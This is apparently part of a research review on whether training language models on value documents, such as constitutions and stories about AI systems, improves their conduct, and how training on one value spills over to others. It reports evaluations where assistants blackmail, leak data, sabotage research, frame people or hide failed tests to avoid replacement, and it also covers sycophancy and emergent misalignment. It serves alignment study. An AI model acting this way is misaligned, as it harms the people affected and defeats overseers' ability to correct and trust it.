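The six figures in bold are clearly above zero. Gemma's figure for America is marginal, and the remaining five could be noise. Only Granite shows a clear effect for both values. OLMo, Qwen and Nemo were more pro-American after the documents alone than after the documents and the cheese conversations. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct part of the data and scoring, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences between models may not mean much. Still, the original result looks less dependable than it did when only one model had been tested.

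A general push towards a value can still be useful. A developer who wants an honest Assistant would be glad if documents about honesty made it more honest on their own, and in several of these models the documents had an effect without the cheese conversations. But the push can't correct the lesson that the model draws from ambiguous demonstrations, and correcting that lesson was the main reason to use value words.

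### From chat demonstrations to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tested higher-stakes behavior, using scenarios from the same family as the blackmail case in the emotion study. The Assistant handles a company's email and can leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Their specification directly addresses this temptation, explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also borrows from Buddhist writing on impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools or emails. The table gives the rate of misconduct for two chat models from Alibaba.

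| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Value documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues reran the released models and measured 3 percent and 11 percent for the last row, so the main finding holds up. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations produced this result alone. The documents also made up for missing reasoning, since models trained on them and then on demonstrations without written reasoning did better than models trained only on demonstrations with written reasoning.

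The documents add less when the developer has more demonstrations. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same misconduct rate. Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer when the demonstrations included written reasoning, and 60 times fewer when they didn't. But when Li and colleagues used 80,000 demonstrations with reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct without the documents. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, at least in situations that demonstrations can eventually cover. The test couldn't show any further benefit because misconduct was already almost zero with both methods.

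### Reasons, advice and stories

Anthropic has the most experience with value documents in a commercial model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced blackmail and similar misconduct after finding it in Claude 4. The tests give the Assistant a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers then average the rates at which it blackmails someone, sabotages research or frames a person for a crime.

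The researchers first wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on demonstrations in which the Assistant doesn't give in. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction that described the model as "deeply opposed to deception" and told it to weigh its ethics openly. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses.

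| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The Assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| It resists and explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | about 1% |
| It advises users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most striking because training the Assistant to give other people good advice also improved its own conduct. In the training conversations, the user could get what she wants by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the Assistant only has to advise her. In the test, the Assistant itself faces the temptation and has tools to act on it. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the imitation test scenarios didn't improve results on audit measures that Kutasov and colleagues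 had held out. The audit results matter more than the test results because a developer can always train on the tests she already has.

The wording of the advice was crucial. As a final step, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, misconduct was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. So a value document can improve an Assistant without being part of the training data, because a model that understands words such as "honest" and "transparent" can use the document to write better demonstrations. This only requires that the model understand those words when they appear in a prompt, which nobody doubts, and not that training on a word change the concept's connections.

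Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents that discuss the constitution, along with stories about admirable AI systems, and then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The documents weren't about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios. In related runs, the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

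Adding about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they narrated what the AI was thinking as it set a boundary or dealt with criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these psychological details mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI systems would have worked as well.

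Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents with conversations that contained the same information, in which a user asks the Assistant about its values and it answers with the document's content. Documents taught the facts of the constitution better, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model has already learned to absorb facts from documents, whereas training on a chat response about an unfamiliar topic might teach it that the Assistant makes things up.

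Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often, which is some evidence against mere memorising. But models trained on more documents would probably improve on both measures even if recall had nothing to do with conduct. Two other findings suggest that the model had only partly applied the constitution to itself. It gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. In one test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A document that says "Claude is honest" may therefore have less effect on an Assistant that a customer has renamed Alex.

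Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning by continuing to train several versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions that had read the constitution documents kept their lead and continued to improve. However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

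### Stories about good and bad AI systems

Other researchers have trained models on documents that show AI systems making choices but don't explain a particular specification. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. In some runs, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well or badly. They then asked the base models to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 short scenarios. They had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

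| Training text | Scenarios used for documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI systems | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI systems | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which extended to the held-back scenarios and lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about good AI systems chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the test was close to the training text. Each scenario in the first column had about 2,800 well-behaved documents on average, and Claude wrote the held-back scenarios to the same pattern. The test also had a small model choose between options A and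 B, which is nothing like hiding a failed test at the end of a long job. Tice and colleagues say that their figures measure inclinations rather than conduct.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same kind of documents on a much more capable model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved systems, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

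On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three versions ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than among the small models and all three behaved much better than those models had. That order did not hold on seven chat tests, which measured such things as compliance with OpenAI's model specification and deception in conversations taken from real use. On these tests, both versions trained on documents behaved at least as well as the version without them, and the kind of document usually made little difference. The version trained on documents showing good behavior did better on blackmail, and the one trained on documents showing bad behavior did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

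On tests where the model used tools, the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly. The version trained on good documents was the best at not falsifying logs and the worst at verifying long documents honestly. OpenAI found that additional reinforcement learning changed the results more than either kind of document did.

OpenAI suggests that the documents work by making AI misconduct more salient. A model trained on thousands of stories about AI systems hiding their mistakes may be quicker to recognize when it could hide one, and may then learn the right response faster from later training. If so, it wouldn't matter much whether the AI in the stories behaved well. Tice and colleagues' results hint at the same effect. After fine-tuning, their model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

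If salience is the explanation, the documents pointed the model to the relevant concepts but didn't determine which side the Assistant would take, which would be a failure of self-attribution. OpenAI also raises the possibility that documents about AI safety help a model recognise that it is being tested.

### Reconciling the studies

The studies differ in so many ways that none directly contradicts another.

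| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Effect far from the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a specification | Demonstrations that fit it | Large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussions of a constitution, and stories | Ordinary chat, in some runs also rewards for harmlessness | Large |
| Tice and colleagues | Accounts of AI systems' choices | Ordinary chat and safety training | Large, but only on similar questions |
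| OpenAI | Accounts of AI systems' choices | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | No consistent effect |

Fiction helped in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, so fiction alone can't explain OpenAI's result. The stories in those experiments showed an AI following Claude's constitution and described its reasoning, and they came with documents that identified the constitution as Claude's. OpenAI's documents describe invented systems with names like Astra and Quill, so they connect the lesson less clearly to the model being trained.

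The absence of safety training seems more important. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the documents worked well only when combined with demonstrations of the conduct they explained. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but that was the stage at which a model might have connected them with the Assistant. The result is therefore a fair test of whether documents work by themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether they improve later training.

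Reinforcement learning could also have erased the effect. Tice and colleagues used none, and Kutasov and colleagues used it to reward good behaviour. OpenAI used it to reward correct answers to technical questions. That reward did not depend on honesty, but training on it changes the model a great deal. OpenAI tested only one mixture of documents at one stage of training and called the results preliminary. It also left open whether 340 million tokens were enough, but Li and colleagues used about an eighth as many, so quantity is unlikely to be the main problem.

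### Contradictory and missing demonstrations

Baines and colleagues varied the later training while keeping the documents fixed. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. A clerk can follow the Qalvori Charter, which favours qualified crews that have had less work, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks of one kind or the other. They then trained it on 8,192 demonstrations in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In another version, 164 of the demonstrations (2 percent) went against the documents. The table gives the results for new cases in which the two rules lead to different choices.

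| Documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% against the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks follow the Charter | Follows it 90% of the time | 13% |
| Clerks choose the cheapest crew | Chooses it 92% of the time | 46% |

The first column repeats the cheese result in a cleaner setting and with a far larger effect. The second column shows how fragile that effect is. The collapse is less strange than it looks when 190 million tokens are compared with 164 examples, because only the 164 examples shift the odds between the two rules, and they all favour the same one. Even if each had a likelihood ratio of only 2, together they would multiply the odds by $2^{164}$.

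If raters approve of flattery in 2 percent of a developer's conversations, and the rest don't distinguish honesty from approval-seeking, the documents may not keep the Assistant from learning to seek approval. A chat test wouldn't reveal the problem either. After the contradictory demonstrations, the model trained on documents about the Charter could still recall its clauses and still described itself as putting rules before profit, about as often as before.

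The same thing happened to a lesser degree with more familiar values. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on email agents, but replaced some of the demonstrations with responses that violated the specification. When none were replaced, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 6 percent of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 44 percent if it hadn't. When 2 percent were replaced, the rates were 31 and 65 percent. At 20 percent, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67 percent of the time, the same as before any training.

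Qwen3 returned to its original rate much later, at 80 percent. So the documents helped at every level that Baines and colleagues tried, but they didn't make the model immune. Li and colleagues had reported more resistance, but their document-trained model already misbehaved about half the time before training on any contradictory examples, so it had little room to get worse.

Gaps in the demonstrations are a separate problem from contradictions. Developers write value documents partly to cover cases they can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the seven Charter clauses that can decide a case, then tested the other two, which appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model not trained on documents about the Charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. Some of this improvement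 came from worked examples inside the documents, which resemble demonstrations. When the researchers replaced these examples with descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models.

In another experiment, demonstrations partly undid what the documents had taught. The documents described "Python 4", an imaginary programming language with rules such as ending each line with two semicolons. Baines and colleagues then demonstrated four of the rules and left out four others. GLM-4.5-Air applied the omitted rules in 75 percent of test problems before the demonstrations and in 50 percent after 1,024 examples. For the smallest model, Gemma 4 12B, the rate fell from 48 to 9 percent. Perhaps a model that sees many programs without a rule learns to write programs without it. If honesty works the same way, demonstrations in which the Assistant admits that it skipped tests, but never tells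 a user anything disappointing, might weaken what it learned from documents about avoiding flattery.

The kind of training also mattered. Baines and colleagues gave a Gemma 4 model the Charter documents and then the ambiguous cases, either as demonstrations or as tasks for reinforcement learning. After demonstrations, it followed the Charter 34 percentage points more often than a model without the documents. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted phrases it could have seen only in the Charter documents but still chose the cheaper crew. These results support the suspicion that reinforcement learning contributed to OpenAI's result. They also show that a model can retain knowledge of a value that no longer determines its behavior.

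*Constitutional Midtraining*, by Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), seems consistent with this view. According to its subtitle, the gains come from the presence of the content. Baines and colleagues' summary says the training helped in several settings, but helped less when the model had to resist pressure or conflict after fine-tuning. A user who hopes to hear that her business plan is good applies this kind of pressure.

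### Early and late documents

All this assumes that a developer adds value documents near the end of pretraining or after it. Tice and colleagues found that adding them near the end worked nearly as well as including them throughout. The fine-tuned model chose badly 15.2 percent of the time when the documents appeared only in the last 1 percent of training, compared with 13.2 percent when they appeared throughout, which took about ten times as much synthetic text.

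Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion. They inserted comments into about 10 percent of the documents in a pretraining collection. Each comment follows a special marker for the Assistant and is written in the first person. It responds to the preceding text in light of a written constitution, often citing particular articles. The comments average 53 tokens and add about half a percent to the training data. One model saw them throughout pretraining, and another saw the same comments only at the end. All the models then received the same chat training, on responses that expressed the same values.

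When models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, only early comments changed their choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. The model with early comments took the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. Early comments also made the model rank truthfulness and justice above other values, while the other models put learning and creativity first. Late comments were enough to make models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers. The dilemmas may have been a harder test than Tice and colleagues' questions, which could explain why timing mattered more. Minder and colleagues scored the dilemmas from the probabilities the model gave each option, so these results too are evidence about preferences rather than conduct.

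Even the early comments depended on later training to connect them with the Assistant. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary chat responses instead of matching ones, the advantage in the dilemmas disappeared. But the chat training didn't have to repeat every value. After the researchers removed all the examples that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with early comments still cited that article at 21 percent of its usual rate, and the model without comments never did. This shows that the Assistant can take up a value that appeared only in pretraining, although the test measured citation, not conduct.

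The values also survived some unrelated training. After 60,000 examples from a chemistry course, every model followed the constitution less well, but those trained with early comments still followed it better than the others. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5 percent of the chemistry data restored most of what the models had lost. A developer could add such examples cheaply, but Minder and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which is the greater threat to trained values in the other studies.

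In one of their smaller experiments, with 1.7-billion-parameter models, third-person comments did little better than no comments on questions about the constitution. This is a concern for value documents because most of them describe the Assistant in the third person. The emotion study suggested that models use many of the same representations for third-person stories and the Assistant's own turns, but this overlap may not be enough if the text doesn't identify the values as the model's own. However, the models in this comparison were small, and third-person documents did work in the Claude experiments, where chat training followed.

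### What the name contributes

In most of these experiments the value word came with explanations, arguments and examples, so it is hard to say how much the name itself contributed. Li and colleagues come closest to separating these elements, using three specifications written around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third of equal length broke each rule into more detailed ones. They used the same amount of training text for each. Explanations and detailed rules both reduced misconduct by the email agent, so a developer can get some of the benefit without appealing to values.

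Explanations did have an advantage against one kind of failure, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. For example, an Assistant with a rule to protect the company might cite that rule as a reason to conceal a failed test.

| Specification | Rules misused, Qwen2.5 | Rules misused, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
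| Rules with explanations of values | 2% | 0% |

This is a good reason to explain a value, but an explanation contains much more than the value's name. The model might have learned as much from the same arguments if they had left out words such as "honesty" or "integrity".

Indirect evidence also comes from a word that the model didn't know. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wanted to fine-tune a model on data containing harmful advice without making the model harmful in general. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained it on 300 million tokens of documents saying that AI systems may behave badly when the new token is present and behave well otherwise. They put the new token in the instructions during fine-tuning and left it out of the tests. The model gave risky advice 21 percent of the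 time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same instructions but hadn't been trained on the documents. The rates of broader misconduct were 17 and 41 percent, respectively.

So documents can give a new word enough meaning to affect what a model learns later. But an ordinary English instruction worked at least as well without any special documents. It told the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice, and it prevented risky advice better than the new token did and other misconduct about as well. The new token also didn't work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues weren't testing values, and their English instruction had the advantage of describing the unwanted conduct directly. Even so, the result is what we would expect if the value-word argument is right, since the English words referred to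 concepts the model already had, while the new token had to acquire its meaning from the documents.

A direct test would compare two sets of documents that differ in one word. One set would describe and explain an "honest" Assistant, and the other would give the same explanations and examples but use the made-up word "blick" instead. Any difference in behavior would come from what the model already associates with honesty. Baines and colleagues' experiment with the trading clerks resembles the "blick" half of this test, because the Charter's name and rules were new to the model. Its weak results on clauses without demonstrations may therefore underestimate what documents about honesty could do, but nobody has yet run the "honest" half with the same amount of text and the same demonstrations.

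## Whether training on one value changes only that value

A developer who trains a model on documents about honesty wants a more honest Assistant. She doesn't want one that is also blunter, more suspicious of users or less willing to write fiction. If the word "honesty" directs the training at one concept, as the value-word argument claims, honesty should change much more than other values do. Selectivity is how far training on one value changes that value and leaves others alone. A simple measure of how far training falls short of it is

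$$R = \frac{\text{average size of the change in the other values}}{\text{size of the change in the trained value}}$$

$R$ is 0 if nothing else changes, and 1 if the other values change as much as the trained one. The ideal is slightly above 0, because honest people admit when they are unsure, and an Assistant that becomes more honest should also admit this more reliably. But if $R$ were close to 1, it would hardly matter whether the developer had written "honest" or "fair".

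### Forty-nine values, trained one at a time

The largest test so far is *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu et al., October 2026), which used 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. Each value is a phrase rather than a single word, and several are kinds of honesty, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and admitting to withholding information instead of claiming not to have it. Another rules out answers that are technically true but misleading, such as the Assistant's remark that all the tests passed yesterday.

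Liu and colleagues used four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of the 49 values for which public data contained enough examples. For preference tuning, they had another model search public datasets for pairs of responses in which one followed the value clearly better than the other. Each value got 4,000 pairs, and no pair was used for more than one value. For supervised fine-tuning, each value got 5,000 conversations, in which another model wrote the replies under an instruction to put that value above everything else. With two methods and four models, this took 392 training runs.

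To test the copies, they generated 11,188 scenarios in which two of the 66 values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener with a frost warning demands a single definite answer on whether to prune some roses today, so a direct answer competes with caution about what the Assistant doesn't know. A judge model scored how well each response followed each of the two values. Averaging a value's scores over all its scenarios gives the model's adherence to it, a number between 0 and 1. If adherence to value $v_2$ is $a$ before training on value $v_1$ and $a'$ afterwards, the generalization score is

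$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

Suppose the developer trains a model to give honest feedback and tests whether it also respects users' choices. If adherence to this second value rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the score is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$, because training has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect adherence. If adherence falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the score is $-0.15/0.6 = -0.25$, because the model has lost a quarter of the adherence it had.

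The average score for the trained value was between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the model and method. For Qwen3 8B with preference tuning it was 0.33, and the average size of the score for other values was 0.18, so $R$ was about 0.55. In that model's most extreme case, training on one value cut adherence to another by 79 percent.

Some of this is unavoidable because the test sets values against each other, so when the trained value wins more often, others must win less often. But each value competes with about 60 others. Before the scaling in the formula, the trained values gained 0.17 on average, which would have lowered each of the other values by only about 0.003 if nothing else had changed. Instead, the other values changed by 0.10. Training on one value therefore favoured that value, but its side effects were far larger than the test alone would produce.

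The side effects were also similar across models trained by the same method. When Liu and colleagues compared the full tables of scores for two different models trained this way, the tables correlated at 0.87 to 0.94. Between preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69. The two methods also used different data, so it isn't clear whether the method or the data explains the lower correlations. Either way, the side effects depend on how the developer teaches a value as well as on which value it is.

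### Predicting the side effects

If training on honesty also changes fairness because the model represents them similarly, a researcher should be able to predict this from that similarity before training. Liu and colleagues used five methods to represent each value as a list of numbers. For each method, they checked whether pairs of values with more similar representations also had higher generalization scores.

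One representation of each value came from running its written description through a sentence encoder, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content end up close together. The similarity of the descriptions barely predicted side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on the trained model's own activations reached 0.45. One of these represents each value by the usual difference between average activations. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and side effects aren't. For example, training on honest feedback may improve admissions of uncertainty more than training on admissions of uncertainty improves honest feedback.

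The 0.05 isn't evidence that the words for values have little to do with how models learn them. It comes from a separate sentence encoder, so it reflects how that encoder groups the descriptions, not how Olmo or Qwen processes them. A fairer test would give the descriptions to the model about to be trained and compare its activations. The same encoder also predicted side effects much better when Liu and colleagues gave it examples of the conduct instead of the description, so part of the problem may be that a one-line description leaves out most of what the training examples contain.

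The other reason is that the training data were examples of conduct, not documents about values. Descriptions of the values guided the models that chose the preference pairs and wrote the conversations, but the trained models learned only from the responses. The results therefore don't show how much training on value documents would change other values. It might change them less, because a document can specify which of several values an example illustrates. In model spec midtraining, for instance, the same conversations about cheese led at least some models to different values depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

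Values can also be harder to dislodge when they are similar to each other. Liu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values. To test how well each copy kept to its values, they inserted a reply that violated one of them into the conversation, as if the Assistant had written it, and had the user answer "Tell me more". Models returned to their values more often when the values in their set had more similar activation-based representations ($\rho = 0.43$). The similarity of the values' descriptions didn't predict this reliably ($\rho = 0.12$). A developer might therefore accept some loss of selectivity if it makes the values she cares about harder to dislodge.

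### Traits that move together

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and honesty-humility, a term from personality psychology for sincerity combined with modesty and a lack of greed. They raised one trait at a time in three models and measured all the others. To raise a trait, they used four methods: a system prompt that asks for it, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewards it.

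The median $R$ was 0.27 over 237 runs that succeeded in raising or lowering the intended trait. This is about half the figure for Qwen3 8B in the study of constitutional values, but the two studies measure change on different scales. Hunter and colleagues had also removed or rewritten test questions whose answers scored on several traits at once, which should make training look more selective.

The side effects fell into three clusters, which appeared in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation.

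| Traits that rise together | Traits that fall as they rise |
|---|---|
| Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy | None |
| Agreeableness, care for the user, care for animals | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| Honesty-humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | None |

In this analysis, sycophancy clusters with narcissism rather than with care for the user, and honesty has its own cluster. The statistical method partly builds in this separation because it is designed to find uncorrelated clusters. The result is therefore only limited evidence that a developer could train an Assistant to be frank with a user about her business plan without making it cold.

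Some traits behave as opposites, so that models that become more agreeable tend to become less punitive. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues found that training on opposite traits did not move the model's activations in opposite directions. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3 8B Base, each on a different trait, and measured the change in each copy's average activations on 50 neutral prompts relative to the base model. All 276 pairs of these changes had a positive cosine.

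Two movements can have a positive cosine even if they are otherwise opposite, because fine-tuning on any trait moved the activations along a common direction, which made up about half of each movement. For example, if two movements share a component of length 1, and their remaining parts each have length 0.9 and point in opposite directions, their cosine is $(1-0.81)/(1+0.81)$, or about 0.1. After the researchers removed the common direction, traits that had behaved as opposites were still no more opposed than random pairs.

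This counts against the simple picture that training on kindness moves a model one way along a scale and training on spite moves it the other way. But the comparison could have missed such a scale, because a spiteful model has little occasion to show spite on neutral prompts, and because each direction reflects everything the fine-tuning changed, including writing style. A better test would compare the copies while they answer someone who has just insulted them.

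### Side effects of any fine-tuning

Much of what looks like a relation between two traits may come from fine-tuning itself. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. To predict the side effects of training on one trait, they assumed it would have the average effect of training on the other traits. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual side effects of supervised fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned models on data that weren't meant to raise any trait, and this shifted the traits of Qwen3.5 9B about half as much as a typical run did.

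The same model drifted back towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, the average shift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two models before the experiment. The fine-tuned copies showed less care for the user and complied with more harmful requests. Training on almost anything seems to remove some of what the model learned when it became an assistant.

In one of the study's most alarming examples, training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations of the log-odds of the judge's scores. But training Qwen3.5 9B on the other traits raised it by 0.56 on average, so part of the effect may come from drift rather than from cooperation. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, which is sensible whatever the cause.

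Training on another model's text can also pass on that model's habits. In the earlier version of the experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from Qwen3 8B, without targeting any trait. Llama's traits moved towards Qwen's with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.71 with answers from GPT-4.1 mini and no better than chance with answers from Nemotron. Since language models write most value documents, a document about honesty may also teach the habits of the model that wrote it.

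Two of the forecasts bear on whether descriptions of traits matter. Asking for a trait in the system prompt had side effects that correlated at 0.58 with those of fine-tuning on examples of it, though some resemblance is expected because the examples probably came from similar prompts. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the definitions and test questions but not the results, correlated at up to 0.35 with the side effects of fine-tuning. Both correlations are far above the 0.05 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used different traits and measures, but its poor prediction still seems more likely to come from the sentence encoder than from the descriptions.

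### Every value makes the Assistant more validating

Developers worry most about side effects that work against the value they wanted. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects using 15 values, including honesty, empathy, creativity and, for comparison, deception and violence. They collected public preference pairs in which only one response expressed the value, and trained eight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters to prefer that response. They also tried naming the value in the system prompt. The table gives the average share of answers on political topics that expressed the intended value.

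| Model | Neither | Training only | Value named in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | 1.9% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 18.7% |
| Mistral base | 1.6% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 26.2% |
| OLMo 2 chat | 2.7% | 3.9% | 53.8% | 56.4% |
| Mistral chat | 2.8% | 4.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% |

In the chat models, naming the value produced nearly all of the effect. In the base models, naming it had no effect before training, but naming and training together had much more effect than training alone. The main tests of side effects used both, so in chat models they mostly show what else a model does when told to express a value, and only secondarily what training on that value does.

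Chat models trained on honesty most often expressed honesty, respect, transparency, fairness and accuracy. Respect is weak evidence of spillover because it was also common in models trained on humour and discretion. Transparency and fairness are more specific and plausibly related to honesty. The honesty models also refused more harmful requests than the original models did, and the chat versions scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. These side effects are helpful, but training on creativity had a less welcome one. It reduced refusals even more than training on violence or deception did.

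Training on each of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and more validating towards the user. Arora and colleagues conclude that value training makes models more sycophantic. If that applies to honesty, training on honesty could make an Assistant less honest when a user hopes to hear that her plan is good, which is when the developer most needs it to be honest.

The result is less worrying for two reasons. First, validation in this test refers only to the language the Assistant uses. An Assistant can say that it understands how much the plan means to the user and still tell her that it will fail. It would be sycophantic only if it also called the plan sound. Second, if violence and deception have the same effect as honesty, the cause is probably something common to all the runs, such as the preference data, in which empathy was by far the most frequent of the 15 values. In that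 case, the result is similar to drift and is weak evidence about how models connect honesty with validation.

In a study that Arora and colleagues cite, Ibrahim and colleagues trained several models to give warmer, more empathetic answers, and the models became more sycophantic and made more factual errors. Similarly, in the emotion study, steering a model towards "loving" made the Assistant praise a user's delusion. Preference tuning can also produce sycophancy even when every dataset is meant to teach good traits, and *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives ChatGPT as an example.

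### Associations between values, or a type of character

There are two ways to explain why training on one value changes others, and they have different consequences for the value-word argument.

One explanation is that the model has a separate concept for each value and has learned from text which values tend to occur together in people. Training on honesty could then also make the Assistant fairer and more modest. Side effects of this sort support the argument that value words point to concepts the model has already learned, because they mean that the training used people's concept of honesty, including its usual connections to other values.

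On the other explanation, training moves the Assistant toward a broad type of character, such as a decent professional or a villain, and the named value is only one sign of that character. Documents about honesty would then make the Assistant more like a decent professional in every respect, and documents about fairness would have much the same effect. This counts against the argument because the developer couldn't use a value word to choose one value over another, though the training may still make the Assistant better.

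Drift is a third possibility, in which the value plays no part at all. The three explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Side effects of training on honesty | Side effects of training on kindness | Effect of documents that say honest people can be tactful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned associations | Follow how honesty goes with other traits in people | Different from those of honesty | Less bluntness, no loss of honesty |
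| A type of character | Every trait of that character | Nearly the same as those of honesty | Little |
| Drift | The same as for training on any data | The same | None |

The most striking evidence that training can change a model's broader character comes from training examples that named no value. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the request made clear that the insecure code was for teaching, so the flawed code was not enough by itself. The effect seems to depend on the sort of person the examples imply, someone who would hand over flawed code without a warning,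 as the persona selection model would predict.

But types as broad as "good" and "bad" don't fit the rest of the evidence. The trained value changed about two to four times as much as the others, whereas a broad type would change many values equally. Hunter and colleagues needed three clusters to account for even half of the variation, and honesty and kindness were in different ones. Narrow misconduct may be better evidence about character than narrow good conduct. Most people answer questions honestly, so an honest answer is weak evidence about the writer's character, while very few people would secretly sabotage a customer's code.

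The evidence for learned associations is also mixed. Activation-based similarities do predict some of the side effects, and they are much the same in different models (an average correlation of 0.84), as expected if the models learned them from similar text. To test the idea more directly, Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the side effects from known correlations between traits in people. The forecast correlated with the results at 0.32, but this does little to support the idea, because Claude did slightly better, at about 0.35, when it had no theory to follow. Cooperation is also associated with kindness in people, but training on it made models less agreeable and more punitive.

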